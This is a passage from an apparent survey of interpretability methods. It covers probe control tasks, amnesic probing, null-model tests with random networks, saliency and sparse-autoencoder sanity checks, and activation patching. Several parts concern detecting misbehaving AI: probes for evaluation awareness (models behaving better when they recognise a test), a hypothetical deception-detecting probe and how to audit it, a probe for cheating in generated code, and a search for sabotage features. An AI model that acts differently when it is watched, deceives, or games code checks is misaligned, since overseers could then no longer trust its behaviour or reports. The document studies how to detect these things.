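The linear probe's score of 71.2 per cent on random tags shows how much it could memorise, but not how much it did memorise in the real task, so selectivity does not measure what share of its accuracy is genuine. The control score may also depend partly on the activations. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompting predicted random tags with 74.5 per cent accuracy, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* therefore questions the assumption that activations contain no information about a random task. Each random tag depends on the word it is assigned to, and activations often contain information about which word that is.

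*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit both the probe and the labels, given the activations. A long list of memorised tags takes more bits to transmit than a simple rule, so the measure can distinguish between two probes with the same accuracy.

Giving each word a random tag is a good control when the likely shortcut is word identity, but other tasks have other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would recover a correct answer when patched in. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. As one control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained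 new probes. The probes trained on the real labels did better in all 50 comparisons, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5.

Sometimes the control rules out memorising almost completely. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for whether a running count was odd or even were at least 99.97 per cent accurate, while the control probes, trained on labels from other sequences, stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50 per cent.

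*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) points out that this kind of control does not carry over directly to a direction computed as a difference of averages. Researchers often compute the averages from one set of examples and score the direction on another, so the direction has little chance to memorise the test labels. A more useful check is then whether a different set of example prompts gives the same direction.

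### A probe that detects something else

A probe can also extract real information from the activations without detecting the property it is named for. For instance, many words nearly always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe for grammatical category may mostly be identifying the word.

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, separated grammatical information from word identity by reversing what a probe does. They predicted BERT's activations from known properties of the text, including its grammar and a fixed vector for each word. They then left out one group of properties at a time and measured how much more of the variation in the activations went unexplained. Leaving out the word vectors had a larger effect, but leaving out the grammar also made the prediction worse. BERT's activations therefore seem to contain grammatical information that word identity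 does not explain.

The same method showed that a probe can succeed by reading a very small part of an activation. In a version of the speech model wav2vec2 trained to recognise speakers, a probe could still identify speech sounds from the top layers with accuracy well above the baseline, even though information about the sounds hardly helped to predict the activations there. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't test whether the model uses the information. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts in Claude, changing a small part of the activation was enough to change the answer.

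The layout of a prompt can confound a probe's results, as word identity can. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) tested probes trained to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. Abductive reasoning means reasoning to the most likely explanation. The examples came from three question sets with different formats, so the researchers trained the same kind of probe to predict each question's source set and number of answer options. They also repeated the original test using only the two sets whose questions had four options. Finally, they predicted the activations from the format, subtracted that prediction, and probed what was left. They concluded that the original probes had detected the format.

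If each mode of reasoning came from only one question set, subtracting everything that identifies the set also removes any linear trace of the mode. The test then shows that these examples cannot support the reading, but the model might still represent the mode. An inspector would need examples of several modes of reasoning in the same format to find out whether it does.

Format matters for safety research too, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) tested probes meant to detect this recognition and found that they responded to prompts that looked like benchmark questions. The researchers had matched test and ordinary prompts for length, and changing the genre or formality did not produce the same response. The layout stopped affecting the probes only when the training examples included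 both kinds of prompt in both layouts. The researchers claim only that the usual probes fail to isolate awareness of being tested, not that models lack it.

Errors in the labels can also inflate a probe's score. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted an error into a model's written reasoning, cut off the rest, and made the model continue. They labeled each continuation by whether it ignored the error, explicitly corrected it, or followed it to a wrong answer. At first they did this by searching for words such as "wait" and "actually". Some of the inserted errors contained such words, so the labels partly recorded which kind of error they had inserted.

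A probe on Gemma-2-9B-IT predicted these labels with 99.9 per cent accuracy. When Jia and Mu had a language model relabel the examples and trained the same kind of probe on the same activations, accuracy fell to 75.0 per cent. The new labels were still imperfect. Another probe, which detected whether the model had ignored the error, was right on 66.7 per cent of 198 continuations labelled by people. Always answering that the model had ignored the error would have been right on 60.6 per cent.

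### Information the model does not use

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, they used only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help a network choose an answer. They then used a separate collection of sentences to train probes to detect tense in the networks' sentence vectors.

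The probe identified tense correctly 82.8 per cent of the time when one recurrent network was trained only on past-tense sentences, and 82.9 per cent of the time when the network was trained on the same number of ordinary sentences. Chance was 50 per cent. Results were similar for other networks and for singular and plural nouns. The probe's accuracy therefore gave almost no indication of whether tense had been useful in training.

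Much of this information came from word vectors that the networks received before training. In a separate comparison on the full training data, starting from random word vectors instead lowered the same network's tense score from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. But even with random word vectors, the probes stayed above chance when tense was useless for the task.

A smaller experiment avoided the complications of real language by having networks judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but probes could detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer units retained less information about it. A network with spare capacity may keep information that training does not push it to discard.

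Ravichander and colleagues showed that accuracy cannot distinguish useful information from useless information, but they did not test whether a given network used a property. Elazar and colleagues did this for BERT with a method they call amnesic probing, which removes the property from the activations and measures the damage. For a single probe direction w, the activation becomes

h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

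If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), removing w's direction from h leaves (0, 4), and the probe can no longer distinguish this activation from any other altered the same way. A new probe may detect the same property along another direction, so the researchers trained one probe after another, removing each one's directions, until a new probe did hardly better than guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered activations of its last layer. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

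| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Directions removed, out of 768 | Word prediction after removal (%) | Word prediction after removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

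Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of the words correctly. This was high because the words were visible in its input. Removing part of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, so BERT probably uses that information or something closely tied to it. Removing phrase boundaries did no damage, although the probes had identified them with accuracy well above the baseline of about 59 per cent. Across six properties, a probe's accuracy was not reliably related to the damage caused by removing the property.

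The last row is much harder to interpret. Removing grammatical relations reduced BERT's word-prediction accuracy to 7 per cent, but it left only 30 of the 768 directions, and removing as many directions at random was nearly as destructive. Elazar and colleagues also gave the removed labels back to BERT and retrained its final step. Accuracy then recovered fully for part of speech but only to 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations, so removing the relations had also removed other information.

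The result for phrase boundaries applies only to the final step of word prediction, and BERT may have used the boundaries earlier. The method also removes only information that a linear probe can find, and later layers can rebuild some of what it removes. Removing part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words still visible, lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points. If removing a property from an early layer doesn't change the output, that is therefore weak evidence that the model did not need the property.

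### Where the information is and where it matters

A property can be easiest to decode at one place in a network but have its effect at another. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, showed this in a vision transformer. This kind of model divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information from the patches and supplies the final answer. They trained a 12-layer model to count between one and ten black shapes, then copied activations between pairs of images, such as one with shapes A and B and one with only A.

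| Activation | Can a linear probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Patches containing a shape, middle layers | Only weakly | Yes |
| Patches containing a shape, final layers | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS token, middle layers | Yes, about 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS token, final layers | Yes | Yes |

The middle-layer result is surprising because shape A is present in both images. Copying A's activation from the image with two shapes into the image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2, so the activation must have contained information about the rest of the image. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still carrying information from the shapes to the CLS token in these layers. By the final layers the transfer is over. A probe can still read the count from the shapes' activations, but the count there no longer affects the answer.

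Part of this result is unavoidable because the network's answer comes from the CLS token, so nothing at the other positions can affect it after the last attention step. The weak probe scores in the middle layers are also uncertain evidence, since the probes had only about 750 training images for vectors with 768 coordinates. But patching suggests that the information in those layers was incomplete. When the researchers copied activations from an image with four shapes into an image with one, the answer rose to 2 or 3 but never to 4. They tested 20 pairs of simple images in a single model, so other networks may show a different pattern.

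An inspector who chose a layer by probe accuracy would have changed the shape patches in the final layers, found no effect, and perhaps concluded that the model did not use them.

### Steering along a probe's direction

Jia and Mu tested whether a direction that predicted how Gemma would respond to an inserted error could also change that response. They took the direction from a probe that detected when Gemma followed the error, and added it to the residual stream at layer 21 with positive and negative strengths. Across 11,556 continuations, adding this direction had no more effect than adding random ones. For example, none of the 726 continuations in which Gemma had ignored the error changed type.

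They then steered along eight directions from a probe that distinguished all three kinds of response. At the strongest setting, 14 of the 57 continuations that had followed the error (about 25 per cent) changed type, and the rest still followed it. With so few cases, the true rate of change could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 37 per cent. Steering along a single direction had changed at most 5 per cent, so its failure did not mean that the model's response was impossible to steer.

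In Xun's experiments on Pythia models, probes worked from the earliest point tested, but steering mostly had no effect. The one clear improvement from steering came in the largest model, at step 8,000 of 143,000, and had disappeared by step 16,000. Xun interprets these results as a delay, in which information becomes readable before it becomes causal, but the experiments found no lasting causal effect.

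Xun also measured the typical size of the activation along the probe's direction. In the largest model it grew 57-fold during training, while a push of length 1 never changed the answer score by more than 0.016 in any model. Xun concludes that the models represented the variable more and more strongly in their activations but used it less and less. This goes beyond the evidence. The measure does not subtract the average, so some or all of the growth could be a constant, like the massive activations in LLaMA2. In the two largest models, random pushes typically changed the score by about 0.03, so the experiment could also easily have missed a small real effect.

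Steering along a probe's direction can also fail for a more general reason, even when the model uses the property. Suppose an activation has two coordinates that both record whether a statement is true. Later layers read only the first, which is noisy, although the second is very precise. A trained probe will put most of its weight on the second coordinate, so pushing along the probe's direction will barely affect the model.

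### Directions that do change behaviour

Some directions found by probing affect a model's behaviour. Marks and Tegmark (2024) found directions in language models that separate true statements from false ones, and changing the activations along them changed the models' behaviour. Barez and colleagues cite this work as an example of validating a probe's direction by intervention. Li and colleagues (2023) got more truthful answers by steering along such directions. Other truth probes still need their own tests, because Tiwari and colleagues found that many of the features aligned with their truth probe had little effect on the model's answers.

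Refusal is another well-known success. Arditi and colleagues (2024) subtracted a model's average activation on prompts it should answer from its average on prompts it refuses. Adding or removing the resulting direction strongly changed how often models refused. According to Barez and colleagues, Arditi's team searched across layers and token positions for the version that steered refusal best, so they chose the direction for its effect on behaviour. Xun and Jia and Mu instead took directions from classifiers trained to predict labels.

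This difference may explain much of the disagreement between the steering results. In the example with two coordinates, the difference between the averages for true and false statements would include the coordinate that the model uses, even though it is noisy, while a trained probe would mostly leave it out. Refusal may also be easier to steer than the response to an error in a chain of reasoning. Barez and colleagues add that a direction that works for one model or task may fail for another, and that steering can succeed through an unintended mechanism. Successful steering shows that the direction influences the behaviour, but not how the model normally produces it.

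### What a reported accuracy needs

Suppose a developer reports that a probe detects deceptive answers with 95 per cent accuracy. If 90 per cent of the test answers were honest, a detector that labelled every answer honest would be 90 per cent accurate. An auditor therefore needs to know what share of the test answers were honest, and the error rate for each type of answer. The auditor should also ask who decided which answers were deceptive, and have people check a sample of the labels.

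How the developer divided the examples also matters. If versions of the same question appear in both the training set and the test set, the probe can succeed by recognising the question. Jia and Mu kept all continuations of a question on the same side of the split. Ravichander and colleagues kept each word that revealed the property on one side of the split, so that memorising those words could not help on the test.

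The developer should use the simplest probe that works and report its score on a control task and on activations from a randomly initialised copy of the model. Scores for every layer and several training runs are more informative than the single best score, because the highest of, say, 40 scores is usually partly luck.

When two properties are correlated, the auditor needs new examples that separate them. For instance, if every deceptive answer in the data follows an instruction to lie, the auditor should collect deceptive answers given without such an instruction and honest answers given despite one. A probe that has learned only to detect the instruction will get both groups wrong.

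If the probe passes these checks, the developer can say that deception, or something closely tied to it, is decodable in the conditions tested. That may be enough for a probe whose only job is to raise an alarm. The further claim that the model uses this information needs an intervention, and the one closest to the probe swaps only what the probe reads. If h₁ comes from a deceptive run and h₂ from an honest one, the altered activation for the honest run is

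h₂ + ((w · h₁ − w · h₂) / (w · w)) w

With w = (1, 0), h₁ = (4, 1) from the deceptive run and h₂ = (1, 3) from the other run, replacing h₂'s component along w with h₁'s gives (4, 3). The probe's output now matches the deceptive run, and the rest of h₂ is unchanged. If this change makes the model's answers more deceptive, and changes of the same size along random directions do not, the model probably uses something that the probe reads.

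If the swap has no effect, the auditor should repeat it at other layers and positions and with more than one direction before concluding that the model ignores the property. The auditor should also test places where the probe scored badly, because the counting model's answer depended on activations from which a probe could barely read the count.

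## The inference that failed in these cases

In most of the failed readings so far, the inspector had measured the quantity correctly. The mistake came in the step from the number to the explanation, which took nearly the same form each time:

1. The quantity has this value.
2. It goes with the behaviour.
3. It is what a person would expect to find.
4. Therefore it is why the model behaved as it did.

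The first three statements can be true while the fourth is false. Suppose a model screens loan applications. A probe reads "high income" from its activations, the reading is higher for approved applicants than for rejected ones, and any bank would consider income. All of this would still hold if the model decided by postcode rather than income, because richer people tend to live in certain postcodes.

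The third statement adds little, because a person's idea of a sensible reason is evidence about the model only if the model decides roughly as a person would. The inspector's expectations also influence which readings they report, since people tend to stop looking once they find one that makes sense.

### The missing premises

The conclusion needs four more premises. The model must use the quantity. The inspector must read it in the right coordinates, so that the number means the same thing inside the model as it does to the inspector. Later parts of the network must not cancel the quantity's effect. And no other explanation must fit the evidence equally well.

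| Error | Missing premise | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable but unused | The model uses the quantity | Phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer | Removing the information |
| One factor of a product read alone | The model uses the quantity (it uses the product) | BERT's large attention weights on separators | Multiplying by the length of the value vector |
| Wrong coordinates | The reading is in the right coordinates | The logit lens in the early layers of BLOOM | Comparing lenses, then swapping concepts |
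| Cancellation | Nothing later cancels it | The first-layer head in GELU-4L | Measuring the total effect |
| Selection | No other account, including chance, fits as well | The BERT neuron that seemed to respond to questions about songs | New data and random directions |

These errors are related, but correcting one does not correct the others. Multiplying an attention weight by the length of its value vector does not rule out later cancellation. The tuned lens has better coordinates than the logit lens but can still print an answer too early. Even if a probe finds the same property in every model and dataset, which rules out chance, the models may not use it.

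The massive activations in LLaMA2 are hard to place in the table because the model depends on them but not on how they vary between texts. They help explain why the model works at all, but not why it gave one answer instead of another.

The fourth premise is the hardest to establish, because networks that behave identically can work differently. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a running count was odd or even. All 30 were perfectly accurate, but when the researchers looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer, they found two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

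Rival explanations can also fit the same network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) gives a minimal example. A model copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. The output can be explained as depending only on A or only on B, and both explanations predict every output correctly, so observing more inputs can't distinguish them. Setting B to 1 when the input is 0 makes the model output 1, which refutes the explanation that uses only A. Setting A to 1 instead refutes the other.

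### The dead salmon

That paper's title refers to a well-known neuroscience experiment. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion the people were feeling. They then tested each of 8,064 voxels, the small blocks that make up a scan, for a change in signal while a photograph was showing. Sixteen voxels passed a threshold of *p* < 0.001, and several of them formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

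A voxel with no real response passes that threshold about once in a thousand tests, so about eight of the 8,064 should pass by chance. Sixteen is not very surprising, because neighbouring voxels share much of their noise and false positives tend to cluster. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even at much looser thresholds.

Bennett and colleagues wanted neuroscientists to make this correction routinely. In the journal version of the study, they reported that between 60 and 75 per cent of the brain-scanning articles in each of five journals in 2008 had done so. *Go Figure*, a paper on how neuroscientists present their images, notes that people often cite the salmon as proof that brain scanning itself is unreliable. It attributes this misreading partly to the study's only picture, which shows the result before correction.

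Méloux and colleagues use "dead salmon" for a similar test of interpretability methods. The experimenter runs a whole analysis on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism and checks whether the analysis still produces an explanation. In their demonstration, they gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights. Some directions in its activations correlated with sentiment at the uncorrected 5 per cent level, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. They also list earlier reports of saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods producing plausible explanations from random networks.

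The comparison with the salmon is imperfect because the dead fish took in nothing from the photographs, whereas a random BERT does receive the review. Its weights scramble the words, but different words still produce different activations, so a probe can pick up traces of "waste" or "wonderful". Sentiment may therefore be decodable from the activations, but it is a mistake to conclude that BERT learned to represent sentiment or that it uses it. Méloux and colleagues similarly write that correcting for the number of tests deals with chance correlations, but not with measuring something other than what the claim is about.

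### Testing a reading against a null model

Their proposal is to compare every explanation with a null model. For a probe, the inspector can build many copies of the network with random weights, train a probe on each, and compute

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

where *B* is the number of random networks and *k* is the number whose probes score at least as well as the probe on the trained model. If 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

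Méloux and colleagues tried this on three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks.

| Property | What they randomised | Layers where the trained model beat the random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, in BERT | All weights | None |
| Parts of speech, in BERT | All weights | Middle layers only |
| Latitude and longitude of named places, in Pythia-160M | All weights except the word vectors | Final layers |

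Every layer of the trained BERT had beaten random guessing at sentiment by a wide margin, so the probe would have looked successful against the usual baseline. The result shows that this probe's score is no evidence that training produced a representation of sentiment, though BERT may still have one.

The choice of null model also matters. Pythia's word vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in the places' coordinates. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38 per cent, and the trained layers did better than the random ones. Because the random networks kept the trained word vectors, the comparison measures what the later layers contributed. If the researchers had randomised the word vectors too, they might have credited the later layers with geographic information that was already in the word vectors.

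Beating a null model shows that the reading depends on what the model learned, but it doesn't show that the model uses the quantity being read.

### Saliency maps that survived random weights

The best-known null test in interpretability is older and was run on image classifiers. A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by how much it supposedly mattered to a network's classification. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random ones, starting at the output and working back until no learned weights remained. If a map explains what the network learned, it should change a great deal when those weights are replaced.

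Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave almost the same maps throughout, while plain gradients and GradCAM did respond to the change. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise each image's label. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit in each image, although the digit's shape was no longer related to its label.

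Adebayo and colleagues compared these maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. The two looked very similar. Edges outline the object in a photograph, which is where people expect a good classifier to look, so the maps seemed convincing for a reason unrelated to the network.

Other methods failed less completely. Integrated gradients and a simpler method both multiply a measure of sensitivity by the pixel's value. After several blocks of the network had random weights, a person could still make out the bird in the maps, but the pattern of positive and negative pixels no longer matched the original. The bird stayed visible because, through the multiplication, the input supplied most of what people saw. A black pixel has a value of 0, so it scores 0 whatever the network does, and a white digit on a black background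 will show up in the map of any network.

A later paper, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that randomizing a model's weights did change the maps from every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified. But passing this test doesn't show that a map is accurate, because a map could change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

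### Features from random networks, and random features

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of test on sparse autoencoders. The researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia models with learned weights and with random ones. They had a language model write a label for each feature and scored how well the label predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones.

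Random weights preserve information about which word is present, so a feature in a random network can respond to one particular word and receive an accurate label. A further control suggests that this explains the scores, which fell to about chance when the researchers gave a token a new random vector each time it appeared.

The range of tokens that features responded to did separate trained networks from random ones. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range, while those in random models mostly still responded to one or a few tokens. The experiment is therefore a reason to distrust the label score, but not to dismiss every feature. Heap and colleagues also found a clearer gap between trained and random networks in the smallest models.

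Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used ordinary trained models and randomised the autoencoder instead. They fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, or let its directions move only a little from random starting points. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

The version whose directions could move is a weaker null baseline than its description suggests. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but a vector of length 1 can meet this condition and still have a component of length 0.6 in a learned direction, which is enough to carry real information. The result shows that a high score does not require freely learned directions, but it does not show that random directions would score as well.

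### Choosing a few readings out of thousands

A large model contains far more heads, neurons and features than anyone can examine, so inspectors search for the few that stand out. Suppose an inspector tests 1,000 attention heads for a connection with some behaviour, and none of them is connected to it. At the 5 per cent significance level, about 50 will still pass by chance. If the inspector then prints the five clearest attention maps, readers will see five convincing heads and won't see the other 995.

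The problem remains when some heads do matter. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 are connected with the behaviour and the test flags all of them. It also flags about 49 of the other 980, so roughly 70 per cent of the 69 flagged heads are false positives.

The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. By the formula above, getting a *p* that small for a single head would take at least 19,999 random networks. Comparing the best head in the trained model with the best head in each random network needs far fewer. This comparison already accounts for the search, because each best head is chosen from 1,000. If the trained model's best head beats the best heads from all 20 random networks in a sample, *p* is about 0.048.

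The inspector can also keep the loose threshold and retest the finds on new data, a use of loose thresholds that Bennett and colleagues accept as legitimate. In the example, a second test at the 5 per cent level would leave only two or three of the 49 false finds. Any reported effect size should also come from the new data. The top score among 1,000 heads is probably due partly to luck, so the original data will exaggerate that head's effect.

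If an inspector looks through 200 features and reports only the three with clear meanings, the *p*-values don't account for that selection, even after statistical correction. Bolukbasi and colleagues, whose annotators found patterns in the top sentences for random directions as often as in those for real neurons, showed how easily this can mislead. Inspectors should therefore report how many components they looked at and how they chose which ones to describe.

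### Taking a blank reading as proof of absence

The opposite error is to conclude that a model lacks some information, or does not use it, because a reading shows nothing. This argument also leaves out a premise, that the method would have shown the information if it had been there. When Claude broke lines at the right width, the Jacobian lens showed almost no numbers, although Claude must have kept track of the line length.

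To measure how many features an autoencoder can miss, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. All four reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. If real models are similar, failing to find a feature for sabotage is weak evidence that the model has none, because the feature would rarely activate if the model's reasoning rarely involved sabotage.

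Methods that examine one unit at a time can also miss information that units carry jointly. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which researchers excluded every neuron that was individually selective for facts about a task, yet could still decode those facts from the remaining neurons together. Joshi and colleagues compare such hidden structure to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

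Strict thresholds also miss real effects. Suppose a head has a real effect three times the uncertainty in its measurement. It has about an 85 per cent chance of passing the ordinary 5 per cent threshold, but only about 15 per cent once the inspector corrects for 1,000 tests. The correction that removes false positives will therefore exclude most heads of this kind, and they will look inactive on a map that leaves them blank.

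*Go Figure* describes how this happened in brain scanning. About 70 teams analysed the same data, and their maps looked inconsistent when only the results above a threshold were shown. The full maps were much more alike, because many teams had found the same pattern at different strengths. An inspector can avoid this mistake by reporting the size and uncertainty of every effect, including those below the threshold.

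A negative result is informative when the inspector has shown that the method can detect the property. One way to show this is to train a copy of the model to have the property and run the same analysis on the copy. If the method doesn't detect the property in the copy, a negative result on the original model is very weak evidence that the original lacks it.

### Are the failures a biased sample?

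We cannot estimate from these cases how often intuitive readings are wrong. A paper showing that a popular method fails is more interesting than one showing that an attention map was right again, so failures are more likely to be published.

Researchers have also reported many successes. He and colleagues registered claims about circuits in seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, then tested them by intervention and confirmed 220 of 223. A typical claim was that a set of at most two or three attention heads could carry the answer to a task, which they tested by replacing those heads' activations. The result is good evidence that intervention can confirm claims about how a network works, but it doesn't measure how often an attention map or a probe would have pointed to the right heads.

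Even a good track record would not make the inference sound. How much a reading should change an inspector's mind depends on how often it appears when the explanation is false:

odds after the reading = odds before × (how often it appears when the explanation is true / how often it appears when it is false)

Suppose an inspector starts with even odds that an explanation is true, and a convincing reading appears in 90 per cent of cases where the explanation is true and 60 per cent where it is false. Seeing the reading raises the odds to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 per cent. If the reading appears equally often in both cases, an inspector who was 80 per cent sure beforehand should still be 80 per cent sure. Null models help to estimate how often a convincing reading appears when the explanation is false, which a collection of successes leaves out.

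### Can a reading be useful without being an explanation?

The other objection is that a reading only has to suggest what to test and does not have to explain anything. Hu and colleagues recommend treating even the choice between neurons, features and circuits as a hypothesis, and Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work from their statistical requirements. This seems right and is compatible with everything above, provided that the inspector reports the result as a suggestion.

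Inspectors also need to measure how well a reading identifies good candidates to investigate. In the web agent that Aghzal and colleagues studied, choosing heads by attention led to a better repair than choosing them by adding noise to one head at a time. But in image classifiers, the neurons that are easiest to interpret have often been poor candidates. These class-selective neurons respond mainly to one category, such as cats. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing them from a trained ResNet-50 network did less damage than removing neurons at random.

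Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, review several such experiments. When researchers removed one neuron at a time, the selective neurons were no more important than the confusing ones, and perhaps less so. Removing many together suggested that selectivity is mildly useful. Leavitt and Morcos had also trained networks with a penalty on selectivity, and found that networks don't need it and sometimes work better with less of it. Hu and colleagues cite other experiments in which changing a legible unit did alter a network's behaviour, so legibility is not always a bad guide. An inspector who uses legibility to choose which components to test should also test an equal number chosen at random, and compare how many in each group matter.

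## Running a causal test of a reading

To test a component, an inspector changes it, runs the model and compares the output with what the reading predicts. Two inspectors can test the same component and reach opposite conclusions because they changed it by different amounts or measured the result differently. Heimersheim and Nanda give practical advice on most of these choices, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) measures how much several of them affect the result. Later experiments have qualified some of the advice.

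This section uses the truth probe that Tiwari and colleagues studied in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as a running example because they report enough detail to show how each choice affected the result.

### Turn the reading into a prediction that could fail

Tiwari and colleagues gave the model factual statements, told it to answer wrongly, and recorded its activations at layer 20 just before it answered "True" or "False". The probe reads one direction in these activations. It separated true statements from false ones with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to break the activations down, and scored how well each feature lined up with the probe by the size of

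w · d

where w is the probe's direction and d is the feature's direction. An inspector who looked at the top of this list would probably conclude that the model uses these features to choose its answer.

If that is right, removing the features should change many answers, and more than removing other features does. If the answers stay the same, the reading fails the test. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating in advance both the quantity to measure and the intervention. Here the quantity is the share of answers that change, and the intervention is removing the features at layer 20.

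The prediction should also cover what will stay the same. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) tests features that seem to detect grammatical errors. It predicts that removing them will affect the model's preferences on ungrammatical sentences, and will affect well-formed sentences no more than removing the same number of random features does. The second part of the prediction would fail if removing the features merely damaged the model.

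### Choose what to change

Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one position, and moving on to single heads or neurons after finding the relevant region. Zhang and Nanda also recommend changing layers one at a time before changing several together. When they restored groups of neighbouring feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 XL, the largest effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-block effects. A result for a group is therefore weak evidence about any one layer in it.

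Tiwari and colleagues also ranked the features by how fast the gap between the "True" and "False" logits changes as each feature's strength changes. Only 12 of the probe's top 100 features were also in the top 100 of this second list, and the overlap stayed at 11 to 14 per cent for lists of other lengths. Two top-100 lists would share fewer than one feature on average by chance, so the rankings are related, but most of their top features differ. The researchers then chose three sets of features to compare: features high on both lists, features high only on the probe's list, and random features.

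The chosen pieces also have to contain the relevant information. Tiwari and colleagues tried the same method on a probe that detects cheating in code written by Qwen3-8B, but the autoencoder's features preserved only 26 per cent of the probe's signal. Removing 50 of these features changed about a third of the probe's classifications on the autoencoder's reconstruction, but only 2 per cent on the real activations. They rightly stopped there, since testing those features would have revealed little about what the probe responds to.

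They also excluded a second truth probe for Gemma, an ordinary trained classifier, although it was at least 98 per cent accurate on its training data. Changing one training setting could replace all but about four of its top 30 features, so they had no stable list to test.

### Choose between ablation, patching and steering

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching to ablation in most situations because it is more specific. An activation in the prompt "The Colosseum is in" may encode that the text is English, that it concerns a landmark, and which one. Ablation removes all of this at once. Patching in the activation from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation changes only the language. However, patching misses any component that behaves the same way on both prompts, even if the model's output depends on it.

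Some researchers create the second prompt by adding random noise to the vector of a key word. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the word with a similar one. On factual questions in GPT-2 XL, noise made the feed-forward blocks around layer 16 look two to five times as important as word replacement did. They also studied GPT-2 small as it completed sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". A few heads normally give 58 per cent of their attention to the correct name. Noise split their attention almost evenly between the two names, but after a word replacement their attention shifted to match the new names, as it normally would.

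Noise therefore seems to disrupt the mechanism as well as hide the information, and Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words instead wherever possible, though they tested no model larger than 6 billion parameters. The results also depend on which words are replaced. Replacing the second "John" revealed only one of the three heads that copy the correct name to the output, while replacing the first two names revealed all three with almost every method.

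Ablation is still useful when no matched prompt exists, but the inspector has to check that the ablation removed the information. *Refit the Probe* deletes the direction a probe relies on and then trains a new probe on what is left. In every case tested, the new probe was as accurate as the old one, because other directions held the same information. If the model uses those directions, its answers may not change, which would lead the inspector to conclude wrongly that the model doesn't use the information.

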